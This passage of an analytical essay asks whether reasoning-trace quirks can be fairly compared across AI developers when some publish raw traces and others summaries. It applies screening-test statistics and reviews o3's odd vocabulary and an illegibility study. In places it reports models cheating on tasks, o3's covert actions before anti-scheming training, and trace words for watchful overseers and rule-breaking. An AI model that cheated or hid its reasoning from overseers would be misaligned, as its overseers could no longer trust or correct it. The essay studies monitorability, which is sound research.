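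**Plans to cheat.** None of these comparisons measured what summarizing does to a plan to cheat. A plan that determines the answer should be harder to leave out than a passing remark, so summaries probably mention many such plans. But a summarizer could describe cheating in neutral terms, as in the invented example. OpenAI's step for removing unsafe content might also remove some plans, depending on what OpenAI counts as unsafe. Evidence in the model's actions would still remain. For example, if a model submits a program that just returns the expected value, an outsider can find this in the code.

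### Early and late quirks

How likely a quirk is to remain visible also depends on where in the trace it occurs. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return a more detailed opening before the summary begins, so a habit in the first few lines is more likely to come through intact. For example, Anthropic says that Claude begins by restating what the user asked, so collections of older Claude traces probably contain many such restatements. Claude Mythos Preview's output lacks the more detailed opening, so its restatements might seem rarer even if it writes as many as earlier models did.

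The GPT-5.6 Sol summary has the opposite bias. In the raw trace, the model counts 1,920 favorable pairings out of 10,395, simplifies the fraction to 128/693 and ends with a short passage about how to present the answer. The summary covers only that last passage and contains no mathematics, so any quirk in the calculation, however conspicuous, would have been missing from it. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that such errors arise because a weaker model is summarizing a stronger one's reasoning.

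### When no summary arrives

Summaries can also be missing, more often under some conditions than others. OpenAI staff wrote in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* that o3's empty summaries were "known and expected" for some requests, particularly those that gave the model tools such as web search. In another message in the thread, staff wrote that the gaps were more common in long conversations and when o3 used tools before writing its final text. OpenAI said it had reversed the change responsible, but a customer replied that the problem persisted.

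OpenAI improved the process for GPT-5, but some summaries were still missing. One customer received summaries for at least half of their GPT-5 requests, and staff later said that GPT-5.2 could still return empty ones, again mainly when tools were available. The customer's settings also affect whether a summary is returned. In 2026, according to *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini returned empty summaries when the customer asked for the "concise" version, while the other settings still worked.

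OpenAI's summaries have been least reliable when models use tools, which is a particular problem for a catalogue of quirks. A model that can run programs and edit files has many more ways to cheat than one that only answers questions, so this is the work where a reader would most expect to find plans to cheat.

Gemini's summaries can be missing for other reasons. Google says there may be no summary if the request was simple and the model reasoned too little, or if part of the reasoning consists of images. This could make a quirk look more common than it is. Suppose 100 requests to Gemini yield 60 summaries, because the other 40 requests were too simple, and six of the summaries contain an odd remark. The remark appears in 10% of summaries but may appear in only 6% of all traces. DeepSeek returns short traces too, so a DeepSeek model with the same habit would show it in 6% of the traces it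 returns.

Researchers can at least avoid counting a missing summary as a trace without quirks by checking for an encrypted record of the reasoning. Google's API returns this record even when there is no summary, and Anthropic's returns it when a customer has chosen to omit the text. No such record appears if Claude skips reasoning on a simple request.

When no reasoning text is available, researchers can examine only the model's answer and actions. The results in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) give an idea of how much is lost. Open-weight models answered questions containing misleading hints, and the paper checks whether their traces and answers acknowledged the hint's influence. In 55.4% of the cases where the trace acknowledged it, the answer did not. For two models, one of them OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figure was above 90%. Only the answer mentioned the hint just 0.5% of the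 time. Acknowledging a hint is a quirk of content, which a model could in principle repeat in its answer, but odd wording that a model uses only in its trace would disappear completely.

### Habits that come from the summarizer

A catalogue can also include quirks that the reasoning model does not have. The summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's work on the letter problem has the heading "Formulating steps", describes the user's approach as "a great way to clarify things" and ends with "Let's dive into this task!" The raw trace has no heading or enthusiasm, and it ends with clipped notes about explaining the answer step by step. Someone who read only the summary might describe Sol as chatty and prone to encouraging itself.

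A sample in Google's documentation has a similar format. Its reasoning text starts with the bold heading "Evaluating the clues" and continues "I'm considering". If summaries from both OpenAI and Google have headings and a first-person narrator, the more likely reason is that both companies asked their summarizers for something pleasant to read, but a cataloguer might attribute the resemblance to similar training.

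However, summarizers do not always add the first-person narration. Claude Opus 4.8's raw traces are full of phrases such as "Let me reconsider" and "I need to estimate", so Claude's summaries preserve a real feature of its reasoning. Readers cannot tell from summaries alone whether a summarizer added a habit, because the same phrase may come from the model in one developer's output and from the summarizer in another's.

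Readers do draw conclusions about models from summaries. The forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* was started by someone who had heard that OpenAI's models reason in gibberish. The reasoning displayed by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 seemed complete and perfectly legible, so they wondered whether Claude was a fundamentally different kind of model. One reply pointed out that the displayed reasoning probably came from a summarizer. Claude's raw traces may be legible too, but a legible summary is poor evidence of it.

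Summaries can contain admissions that are missing from the raw traces. In Betley and colleagues' giraffe task, some summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning included an admission that the bet had influenced the estimate, but none of the raw traces did. The same was true when Claude had to choose activities at random. In a third task, Claude estimated how likely the AI bubble was to burst for a user thinking of investing in Anthropic, and denials of bias were more common in the raw traces than in the summaries. The summarizer may have detected that Claude was adjusting its answer and stated this openly when Claude had not. If so, the summary would be more accurate about the cause of the answer but would make Claude look more candid than it was. Because the summaries and raw traces came from separate runs, the study can't show exactly which sentences the summarizer changed.

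Researchers who use summaries as data can run into the same difficulty. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports scores for about 1,000 summaries of low-effort reasoning and about 1,000 of high-effort reasoning, on features such as attention to the dates of sources. Both judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave higher scores at high effort. Using two judges guards against the bias of either one, but both read the same summaries. The summarizer presumably had longer traces to draw on at high effort, which may partly explain why it mentioned these features more often. The researchers would have needed GPT-5.5's raw traces to separate the model's habits from the summarizer's.

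## How large a false difference can unequal access create?

Someone who reads a trace to look for a quirk can miss one that the model wrote or report one that it didn't. If we know how often each mistake happens, we can calculate how different two developers' models can look when the quirk is equally common in both. With plausible error rates, the quirk appears three times as common in the models of a developer that publishes raw traces as in those of a developer that publishes summaries. The same error rates can also reverse the ranking of two developers whose models really differ.

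### Reading a trace as an imperfect test

Epidemiologists describe a test's errors with two numbers, sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of traces with the quirk that the reader flags, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of traces without it that the reader does not flag. A trace counts as having the quirk if the raw version has it, even if the reader saw only a summary. Both numbers therefore depend on the text as well as the reader, and the same careful reader could have high sensitivity with raw traces and low sensitivity with summaries.

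Let *p* be the true rate of the quirk. Traces with the quirk make up a share *p* of the total, and the reader flags a fraction *Se* of them. The other traces make up a share 1 − *p*, and the reader wrongly flags a fraction 1 − *Sp* of those. The observed rate, *q*, is the sum:

*q* = *Se*·*p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *q* = *p*(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*), and solving for *p* gives the correction:

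*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI judges, language models that grade other models' output.

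The correction can matter a lot even when a test is good, as a medical example shows. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. The corrected rate is 2.4%, less than half the observed one. Only 3.1% of women without HIV would test positive, but they outnumber women with HIV by so much that they account for most of the positive results.

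Rare quirks pose the same problem, because a reader who wrongly flags 2% of clean traces will report a 2% rate for a model that doesn't have the quirk.

### A threefold difference between identical models

Suppose that developer A publishes raw traces, developer B publishes summaries, and both models have a quirk in 20% of their traces. Assume for illustration that readers have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 with raw traces, and 0.30 and 0.99 with summaries. Sensitivity is low for summaries because summarizers drop most odd wording and probably many passing remarks. Specificity is slightly higher because tidy prose contains less that a reader could mistake for a quirk.

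Each developer has 1,000 traces, and 200 of them have the quirk. Readers of A's traces flag 190 of those 200 and 16 of the 800 without the quirk, for an observed rate of 20.6%. Readers of B's traces flag 60 of the 200 and 8 of the 800, for an observed rate of 6.8%. A's model therefore appears to have the quirk about three times as often as B's, even though the models are identical.

The table adds two other cases with the same error rates.

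| True rate at A | True rate at B | Observed at A (raw traces) | Observed at B (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20.6% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

In the second row, B's model has the quirk three times as often as A's, yet A's looks slightly worse. B's true rate would have to pass 35.5% before readers saw more of the quirk in B's model than in A's. In the last row, neither model has the quirk, but readers still report it twice as often in A's because they make more false reports with raw traces. The false difference therefore comes almost entirely from what summaries leave out when a quirk is common, but can come from readers' mistakes about clean traces when it is very rare. Checking each flagged trace a second time would mostly fix those mistakes.

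Low sensitivity would distort the comparison much less if it affected both developers equally. With the same *Se* and *Sp* for both, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (*Se* + *Sp* − 1). If A also published summaries, the true rates of 10% and 30% would appear as 3.9% and 9.7%. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 6, but the developers would still be ranked correctly.

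Nobody seems to have measured the sensitivity of any developer's summaries, so 0.30 may be too low or too high. The nearest figure comes from the misleading-hint tests in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. The trace mentioned the hint in 9,222 cases, and in 3,402 of those the answer did too. If the trace is treated as the truth, someone reading only the answers would have a sensitivity of 0.37. (The paper's 55.4% is a share of all 10,506 cases, including those where neither text mentioned the hint.) A summary should do better than an answer for a quirk like this one because it describes the reasoning, but for odd wording its sensitivity could easily be below 0.30.

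The average also hides large differences between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers, so the sensitivity was zero. The hint appeared only in the trace in 23.7% of cases for DeepSeek's R1 and 92.5% for its V3.2-Speciale. An observer who relied on answers would probably have reported a big change between the two DeepSeek models, when much of the change was in how often a thought in the trace also appeared in the answer.

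Rankings also reverse in real data, even when researchers have every raw trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 traces from 12 open-weight models that had followed a misleading hint, and used three methods to classify whether each trace acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of the traces. Adding a panel of three AI judges for the traces that the search missed raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone found it in 69.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

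These classifiers measured partly different things. The phrase search looked for any mention of the hint, while Claude judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, so the reversals don't show that one method was accurate and another was not. But they show that changing the method can reorder models even when the text stays the same, and comparing raw traces with summaries changes the text too.

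### Why the correction rarely rescues a comparison

With the right error rates, the correction recovers the true rate exactly. B's observed 6.8% becomes (0.068 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.30 + 0.99 − 1), which is 20%. But measuring the sensitivity of B's summaries requires a sample of B's raw traces, which outsiders don't have.

They can try a range of values instead. If the specificity is 0.99 and the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, an observed 6.8% fits true rates from about 12% to 31%. B's models might therefore have the quirk anywhere from a little over half as often as A's to one and a half times as often. Lowering the specificity to 0.95, with sensitivity back at 0.30, would reduce the corrected rate to 7%.

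The data rule out some combinations of sensitivity and specificity. A specificity of 0.93 would give a negative rate, because false reports alone would exceed the 6.8% that readers observed. Edwards and colleagues advise leaving out such impossible values when trying a range. Here that excludes only specificities below 0.932 and sensitivities below 0.068, which doesn't narrow the range much.

Reading more summaries does not help much either. Even if the error rates were known exactly, dividing by a small (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) magnifies chance variation. With 1,000 traces each, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points for A and 5.4 for B, so a reader would need about four times as many of B's summaries to match the precision of A's raw traces. If the assumed sensitivity is wrong, the corrected rate will be biased no matter how many summaries are read.

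Measuring error rates on an open developer's models and applying them to every developer can enlarge the false difference. In the example, correcting B's 6.8% with A's error rates gives about 5%, against 20% for A, so the false difference grows from threefold to nearly fourfold. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same effect with real models. AI judges graded biology answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's uncorrected grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie or a Gemma lead.

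The judge was much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen. *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler shows that the error from sharing error rates between models grows in proportion to 1/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1), so sharing is most dangerous when the test is poor. In the example here, *Se* + *Sp* − 1 is 0.93 for raw traces and 0.29 for summaries. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but the same formula then gave an interval from about −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful in practice.

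If a developer omits the trace, readers cannot correct the observed rate of a quirk of wording that appears only there. Sensitivity is 0 and specificity is 1, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Readers will observe a rate of zero whether the model has the quirk in none of its traces or in all of them. The true rate can be anything from 0 to 100%, and collecting more answers will not narrow that range.

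Zero is also hard to interpret when some evidence gets through. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch it reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can't turn an observed zero into a positive rate, so the corrected figure would also have been zero. If the judge had had an independent one-in-five chance of catching each defect, it would have missed all 23 less than 1% of the time. More likely, it was unable to detect whole types of defect. A summarizer instructed to write clean English might similarly remove nearly every Chinese word while keeping most of the plans to cheat. A single sensitivity for "summaries" would therefore be misleading, and each kind of quirk needs a separate estimate.

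### How many traces people read

Many catalogues record only whether anyone has ever seen a quirk in a developer's models, rather than its rate, so their entries depend heavily on how many traces people have read. If a quirk occurs in a share *p* of traces and a reader never misses it, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent traces is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a quirk occurs in 1 of every 10,000 traces, someone who reads 1,000 traces has a 9.5% chance of seeing it. The chance rises to 63% at 10,000 traces and to above 99.99% at 100,000. If two developers' models both have the quirk at this rate, but people have read 100,000 traces from one and 1,000 from the other, there is a 90% chance that the catalogue will list it for the first developer alone, even if both publish raw traces.

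With a sensitivity of 0.30, summaries reduce the chance of noticing the quirk in 1,000 traces from 9.5% to 3%. A reader who wants a 95% chance of seeing it needs about 30,000 raw traces or 100,000 summaries.

The same reasoning limits what a reader can conclude from finding no cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the "rule of three", under which the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, if no cases turn up among *n* patients. A reader who finds no cases in 1,000 raw traces can therefore say that the rate is probably below 0.3%. For 1,000 summaries with a sensitivity of 0.30, the limit is 1%. The guide also advises researchers to ask how thorough the search was, because the rule assumes that it would have found any cases.

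These calculations assume that the traces are independent, which is optimistic. A thousand traces about school mathematics may never show a habit that is common when a model edits files.

Developers can read far more of their models' conversations than outsiders can. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4, with identifying details removed. A habit that occurred in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 130 times in that sample. Outsiders can partly make up for this by having a new model write the next reply in each conversation from WildChat, a public collection. OpenAI reports that this method can reveal failures specific to one model, such as GPT-5.1 Thinking's habit of calling its search tool as if it were a calculator. But that quirk is something the model does, and larger samples of replies won't reveal the wording of a hidden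 reasoning trace.

Researchers can also extrapolate from a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce a given behavior in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found that the largest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast behavior at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. But their method needs someone to specify the behavior and recognize it in the output, so it would be of little use for a strange word that nobody has noticed yet.

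### Which kind of bias is it?

Unequal access "confounds" comparisons between developers in the everyday sense of the word. Epidemiologists, however, distinguish several problems that this sense covers, because they have different remedies.

The broadest term for both problems described so far is ascertainment bias, a false difference that arises because people observe one group more closely than another. Catalog of Bias' *Ascertainment bias* includes cases where one group gets more intense surveillance or screening. Here, people read more traces from some developers' models than from others, and can see more in each trace.

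In a well-documented medical case, cheap ultrasound scans became widespread in South Korea, and by 2011 the recorded rate of thyroid cancer was 15 times that of 1993, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. *Thyroid Cancer Screening in South Korea Increases Detection of Papillary Cancers* (2016) compared the country's 16 regions, using a survey of 226,873 people. Regions with more screening recorded much more thyroid cancer (a correlation of 0.77) but did not have more deaths from it (−0.08, though with a wide margin of error). Only papillary cancer, one type of the disease, increased with screening.

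As concern grew about unnecessary diagnoses, screening lost favor, and the recorded national rate fell from 115.0 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 63.5 in 2015. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that deaths did not follow the earlier rise in recorded cases or this fall. But a later study, *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found that mortality was lowest in 2013 and rose until 2018, and raised the possibility that doctors had begun to overlook dangerous cases. Still, a fifteenfold rise in recorded disease with no matching rise in deaths is hard to explain without screening.

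The tumors were real, as are the Chinese words in DeepSeek's traces, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a heavily screened region had more disease than its neighbors. Researchers could test that conclusion by counting deaths, which they could do whether or not anyone had been screened. There is no similar independent record of a quirk that exists only in the wording of a trace.

Differential measurement error is a narrower term, meaning that measurement accuracy varies between groups, as when readers miss 5% of cases at one developer and 70% at another. *Assessing risk of bias* (Luijendijk, Page and colleagues, 2020) explains that it can arise in medical trials when an assessor knows which treatment a patient received and records the result differently because of it. Trials prevent this by hiding the treatment from the assessor. Hiding the developer's name from trace readers would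 remove their prejudices, but it would not restore the words that the summarizer removed.

Selection bias comes from how people choose which models or traces to study. Suppose developers A and B each have ten models, two of which have a certain quirk. Users post strange excerpts from A's two, so researchers study those. B's users see only clean summaries and post nothing, so the researchers study B's two most popular models. They find the quirk in both models from A. If popularity is unrelated to the quirk, there is a 62% chance they find it in neither model from B. This could happen even if B gave the researchers its raw traces for the study.

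Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured a selection effect of this general kind. They edited arithmetic problems and checked whether a model's answer changed as it should. For GLM-5.3, the rate was 7.4 percentage points higher when they counted only the problems that the model had originally answered correctly. They show that this gap exactly equals the covariance between answering correctly at first and changing the answer as expected, divided by the share of traces kept. Filtering therefore creates no gap if it is uncorrelated with what the researcher is measuring. A catalogue of excerpts that people found strange enough to post clearly does not meet that condition.

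Confounding in the strict sense requires a common cause that influences both which developer's model people use and whether the quirk occurs. The task is an obvious candidate. Suppose both developers' models have a quirk in 30% of programming traces and 10% of all others, and programming makes up 80% of the traces collected from A but 20% of those from B. The overall rates are then 26% for A and 14% for B, even if readers make no errors and see raw traces from both. The difference between the two sets of traces is real, but it is caused by the mix of tasks.

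Type of access changes what observers record but not the true rate, so it doesn't fit this definition unless a developer's decision to show or hide traces also changes what its models write. The usual remedy for confounding, comparing like with like, therefore doesn't fix the access problem. If the researchers in the last example looked only at programming traces, the false difference due to tasks would disappear. But if B published summaries, and readers made errors at the rates assumed earlier, the researchers would still see the quirk in 29.9% of A's programming traces and 9.7% of B's.

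## Do OpenAI's models really reason in stranger language than Anthropic's?

OpenAI's models probably do reason in stranger language than Anthropic's, but nobody has measured the difference fairly. Researchers who read the raw traces of OpenAI's o3 found a bizarre vocabulary, while the few raw Claude traces examined so far are mostly in ordinary English. However, much of the Claude text in these comparisons was summarizer output. The best-known study of garbled reasoning found that Claude was the only family of reasoning models with consistently readable traces, but it included no OpenAI models. Its author has since conceded that some of its claims lack good evidence.

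The answer also depends on what "strange" means. A model can use ordinary words in odd ways, slip into other languages, or write text that nobody can follow. These habits don't always occur together, and OpenAI's models stand out most clearly for their odd use of words.

### The odd words in o3's traces

The main evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. To stop o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, from secretly misleading the people they work for, the researchers trained both to reason about rules against such behavior before acting. According to OpenAI, this cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but the results relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. The researchers had the raw traces, but parts were very hard to read.

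One passage of o3's reasoning, which 1a3orn quotes, contains "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In another, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and returns to the task. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, says that a typical o3 trace on a hard science question starts odd but readable and soon turns into this kind of text.

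Schoen and colleagues compared o3's word frequencies with those of web text from around 2017. o3 used "marinade" at 8,344 times the web text's rate on science questions and 6,943 times on alignment tests. For "overshadow", the ratio reached about 60,000.

Such ratios are so large partly because the words are rare in ordinary text. If "marinade" makes up one in every million words of web text, then at 8,344 times that rate o3 would use it about once every 120 words, or once every 1,200 words if the word were ten times rarer on the web. Either way, a reader would expect to find it in a trace of several thousand words, even one that has nothing to do with cooking.

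1a3orn argues that if o3 used odd words to hide its thoughts from overseers, it should use them more when its alignment is being tested, but "marinade" was more common on science questions. This also makes it unlikely that the vocabulary appears only in tests that Apollo designs to provoke deception.

The odd words became more common as OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning to improve its abilities. The frequency of "autop", which o3 seems to use for various kinds of testing software, rose considerably from near zero. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who examined raw traces from before o3's safety training, found that some words also changed meaning. Early on, o3 rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more of those uses referred to something outside the scenario that might be overseeing or scoring the model. "Redwood", presumably from the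 AI safety organization Redwood Research, became a label for nearly anything to do with safety or testing. Across five of the tests, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

Only some of the odd words acquired a clear meaning. The Decoder's report on the 2025 study says that "watchers" often meant human overseers and that "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to go with rule-breaking, while the meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" kept shifting. A reader could learn the first three words as jargon, but the last two may have no stable meaning.

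Schoen has reported that long repeated strings of odd words were far more common in the finished o3 than in the version OpenAI had before safety training, and attributes most of them to that training. This surprised both Schoen and nostalgebraist, who disagree about much else. The earlier version did sometimes use such words. Part of a trace from it, which Schoen had posted in the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, contains the phrase "overshadow parted illusions". Because the two versions differ in how often these strings appear, a description of "how o3 reasons" needs to specify which version it means.

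### Does o3 actually reason in these words?

A model could write "marinade" constantly without using it to think. Its language would then still be strange, but closer to a verbal tic than to a private language.

1a3orn suggests ways to tell these possibilities apart. Deleting the odd words should make o3's answers much worse if the words carry real reasoning, but should make little difference if they are habits that happened to accompany successful attempts in training. Another possibility is that a burst of nonsense helps the model abandon a line of thought that isn't working. In that case, the nonsense should come in large blocks, and deleting it should make the answers moderately worse.

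nostalgebraist tried asking o3 itself. They gave the model the phrase "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" and told it to think until it had worked out the meaning. The reasoning they quote looks raw, although OpenAI has never routinely offered o3's raw traces to customers. o3 treated the phrase as a puzzle. It counted letters, looked at initials and tried synonyms. Then it fell into a loop of the same words, repeating one 14-word sequence 14 times. When it resumed the puzzle, it tried shifting each letter along the alphabet, without noticing that it had just been writing in the language it was trying to decode.

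This makes it hard to believe that the loop was useful. Schoen objects that a model may be able to use words in its own reasoning even if it can't explain them when they appear in a user's message, since models learn to handle the two kinds of text differently. The objection has some force, but in nostalgebraist's example, o3 also fails to recognize words in its own trace.

Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree less than their argument suggests. Schoen thinks the repeated strings are almost certainly useless but that some other uses of odd words are functional, and nostalgebraist allows that some may be. For example, "Watchers might check" expresses a thought that would change if "watchers" were removed. So o3 probably does reason in slightly unusual language, mixed with a much larger amount of strange text that contributes little.

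### Did the researchers choose the strangest examples?

Most people know o3's reasoning only from excerpts, which can be misleading. One skeptic in the online debate guessed that the published examples might be the strangest out of a thousand. Schoen replied that the 2025 paper nearly always printed a randomly selected example beside any that the researchers had picked, and another participant pointed to the word counts. The skeptic then agreed that the odd words were very common, but was still reluctant to draw broad conclusions from the examples.

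The word counts are better evidence than excerpts because they cover whole sets of traces and don't depend on which passages a researcher picks. But they don't show how readable a typical trace is. A trace with "marinade" in every tenth sentence might be easy to follow, while one with the same number of "marinades" in a single block might contain a page of nonsense.

The counts also have a selection problem. The researchers reported words like "marinade" because o3 overuses them, and any model will look peculiar if it is judged by the words it overuses most. Claude's raw traces might contain "let me reconsider" hundreds of times as often as web text does. A fair comparison would find the most overused words in each model's raw traces and compare the lists. A cooking term in a chemistry problem would probably still stand out, because the task gives no reason to use it. But the figure of 8,344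 can't be compared with zero for Claude, because a summarizer would most likely have removed such a word before anyone could count it.

### Differences among OpenAI's own models

The evidence about later OpenAI models is more mixed. METR, the evaluator that received GPT-5's reasoning under a nondisclosure agreement, published raw excerpts containing "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow". GPT-5 also had a habit, which o3 lacked, of writing a stray pair of quotation marks where a word should be. One excerpt has the line "Now sedation." in the middle of a programming task. METR labeled that excerpt cherry-picked, though a reader of the report thought even the report's randomly chosen trace was harder to follow than o1's reasoning. Another reader, commenting on 1a3orn's essay, noticed that nearly every block of dots in METR's excerpts was exactly 16 dots long.

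The same vocabulary reportedly appears in METR's excerpts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. Two published traces from GPT-5.2 have none of it, although their clipped style resembles o3's. Two traces are too few to show that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

Language mixing, by contrast, was more common in a later programming model. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's safety report for that model, gives figures from Apollo Research, which tested a nearly finished version. Non-Latin script made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2 called Robin Alpha. Apollo said the foreign words often made sense in their English sentences and were more frequent when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

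These percentages describe the models' raw reasoning, so this comparison, unlike most between developers, doesn't set raw text against summaries. If Apollo used similar tests for all three models, mixing rose about 34-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex. But counting non-Latin script is a crude measure, because it would miss French or Spanish words and could include Greek letters in equations.

Customers would have had little chance of noticing the change, because a summary in clean English would replace the foreign words whether they made up 0.016% of the trace or 0.55%. The summary would also hide the contrast with GPT-5, in which odd English words were conspicuous but other scripts were rare. A catalogue with a single entry for "OpenAI's strange language" would combine two habits that became prominent in different models.

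OpenAI's models may also not be independent cases. Because GPT-5 shares o3's unusual words, several readers suspect that OpenAI trained it partly on o3's traces or developed it from the same underlying model. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this. If it is true, finding "marinade" in both models is not much stronger evidence about OpenAI's general approach to training than finding it in o3 alone, because one unusual training run could have started a habit that later models inherited.

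nostalgebraist sees a broader pattern in OpenAI's models, which they describe as overlearned verbal reflexes. They point to the unusual typography of o3's answers, and to a version of GPT-5.2 for chat that kept announcing in headings how gently or firmly it was about to speak. Anyone can check these habits because they appear in the answers. But nostalgebraist describes them from experience and gives no counts for other developers' models, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it.

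### The illegibility study and its correction

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose's 2025 study of 14 models, looked like the most direct comparison between developers. It tested ten reasoning models (DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six Claude models) and four others (DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's output). Jose gave them difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, removing the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the text, and the harder it was to read, the higher the score. Text that scored 3 was somewhat condensed, and text that scored above 5 was difficult to follow. For some analyses, Jose split each trace into pieces of about 5,000 characters and had each graded separately.

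The table shows average scores for some of the models, plus a 2026 result from nostalgebraist, who repeated the R1 test on a different company's servers.

| Model | Developer | Average illegibility | Type of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek | 4.59 | Raw trace from an outside host |
| R1, original test | DeepSeek | 4.30 | Raw trace from the host Targon |
| QwQ | Alibaba | 3.78 | Raw trace from an outside host |
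| R1, repeated test | DeepSeek | 2.28 | Raw trace from the host Novita |
| Six Claude models | Anthropic | No illegible traces reported | Probably summaries of most long traces |

The study can't show whether OpenAI's models reason in stranger language than Anthropic's because it included no OpenAI reasoning model. Jose could not have analyzed o3 the same way as the other models, since OpenAI's API did not return its raw reasoning traces.

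The Claude result is also weaker than it looks. When the paper appeared in October 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only Claude reasoning model that still gave ordinary API customers its full trace. Later models returned a summary once a trace became long. Unless Jose had special access, at most one of the six Claude models supplied raw text throughout. Jose also found that traces usually became harder to read as they went on, so the summarizer would have rewritten the part of Claude's traces most likely to be garbled.

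#### The same model on another server

The R1 result has a different problem. R1 is open-weight, so many companies run copies of it, and Jose used one through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. nostalgebraist, who had read many R1 traces and found even the long ones fluent, thought Jose's examples looked like the output of a badly configured server. Such a server can make R1 produce nearly random words in its answers as well as in its reasoning.

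To check, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code with Novita as the host instead, and no R1 trace scored above 5. In Jose's data, nostalgebraist calculated that 20.3% of R1's traces scored 7 or more, though the paper had reported 29.4%. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts had compressed the model's parameters to the same 8-bit format, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference between hosts.

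DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own API, so nostalgebraist could not compare either copy with an official one and compared the accuracy of their answers instead. Novita's copy got 28.8% wrong and Targon's 40.3%. On the questions where Targon's traces had been least readable, with an average score of at least 7, Targon's copy was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. A faulty server could easily make a model less accurate and less readable, but it would be odd for one to improve both.

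Jose found this convincing and conceded that bad hosting had contaminated the results. Jose had trusted the other copies because Jose remembered the readable ones as compressed, and said it would have been better to test how well each host's copy performed. Another researcher reported similar trouble reproducing the R1 result in the comments on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, and described the attempt in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*

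The correction also affects other claims about DeepSeek. The trace with the phrase "benz Sibelius" came from Jose's study, so it may reflect a badly run copy of R1 rather than a quirk. The contrast between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which seemed to show that reinforcement learning causes illegible reasoning, becomes much weaker for the same reason.

It also shows that a raw trace can be misleading, because a faulty host can add quirks, and only open-weight models have many hosts. Summaries tend to hide quirks. Comparing Jose's R1 traces with Claude's summaries would therefore have made DeepSeek's model look stranger than Anthropic's for both reasons.

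#### Disagreement about the grader

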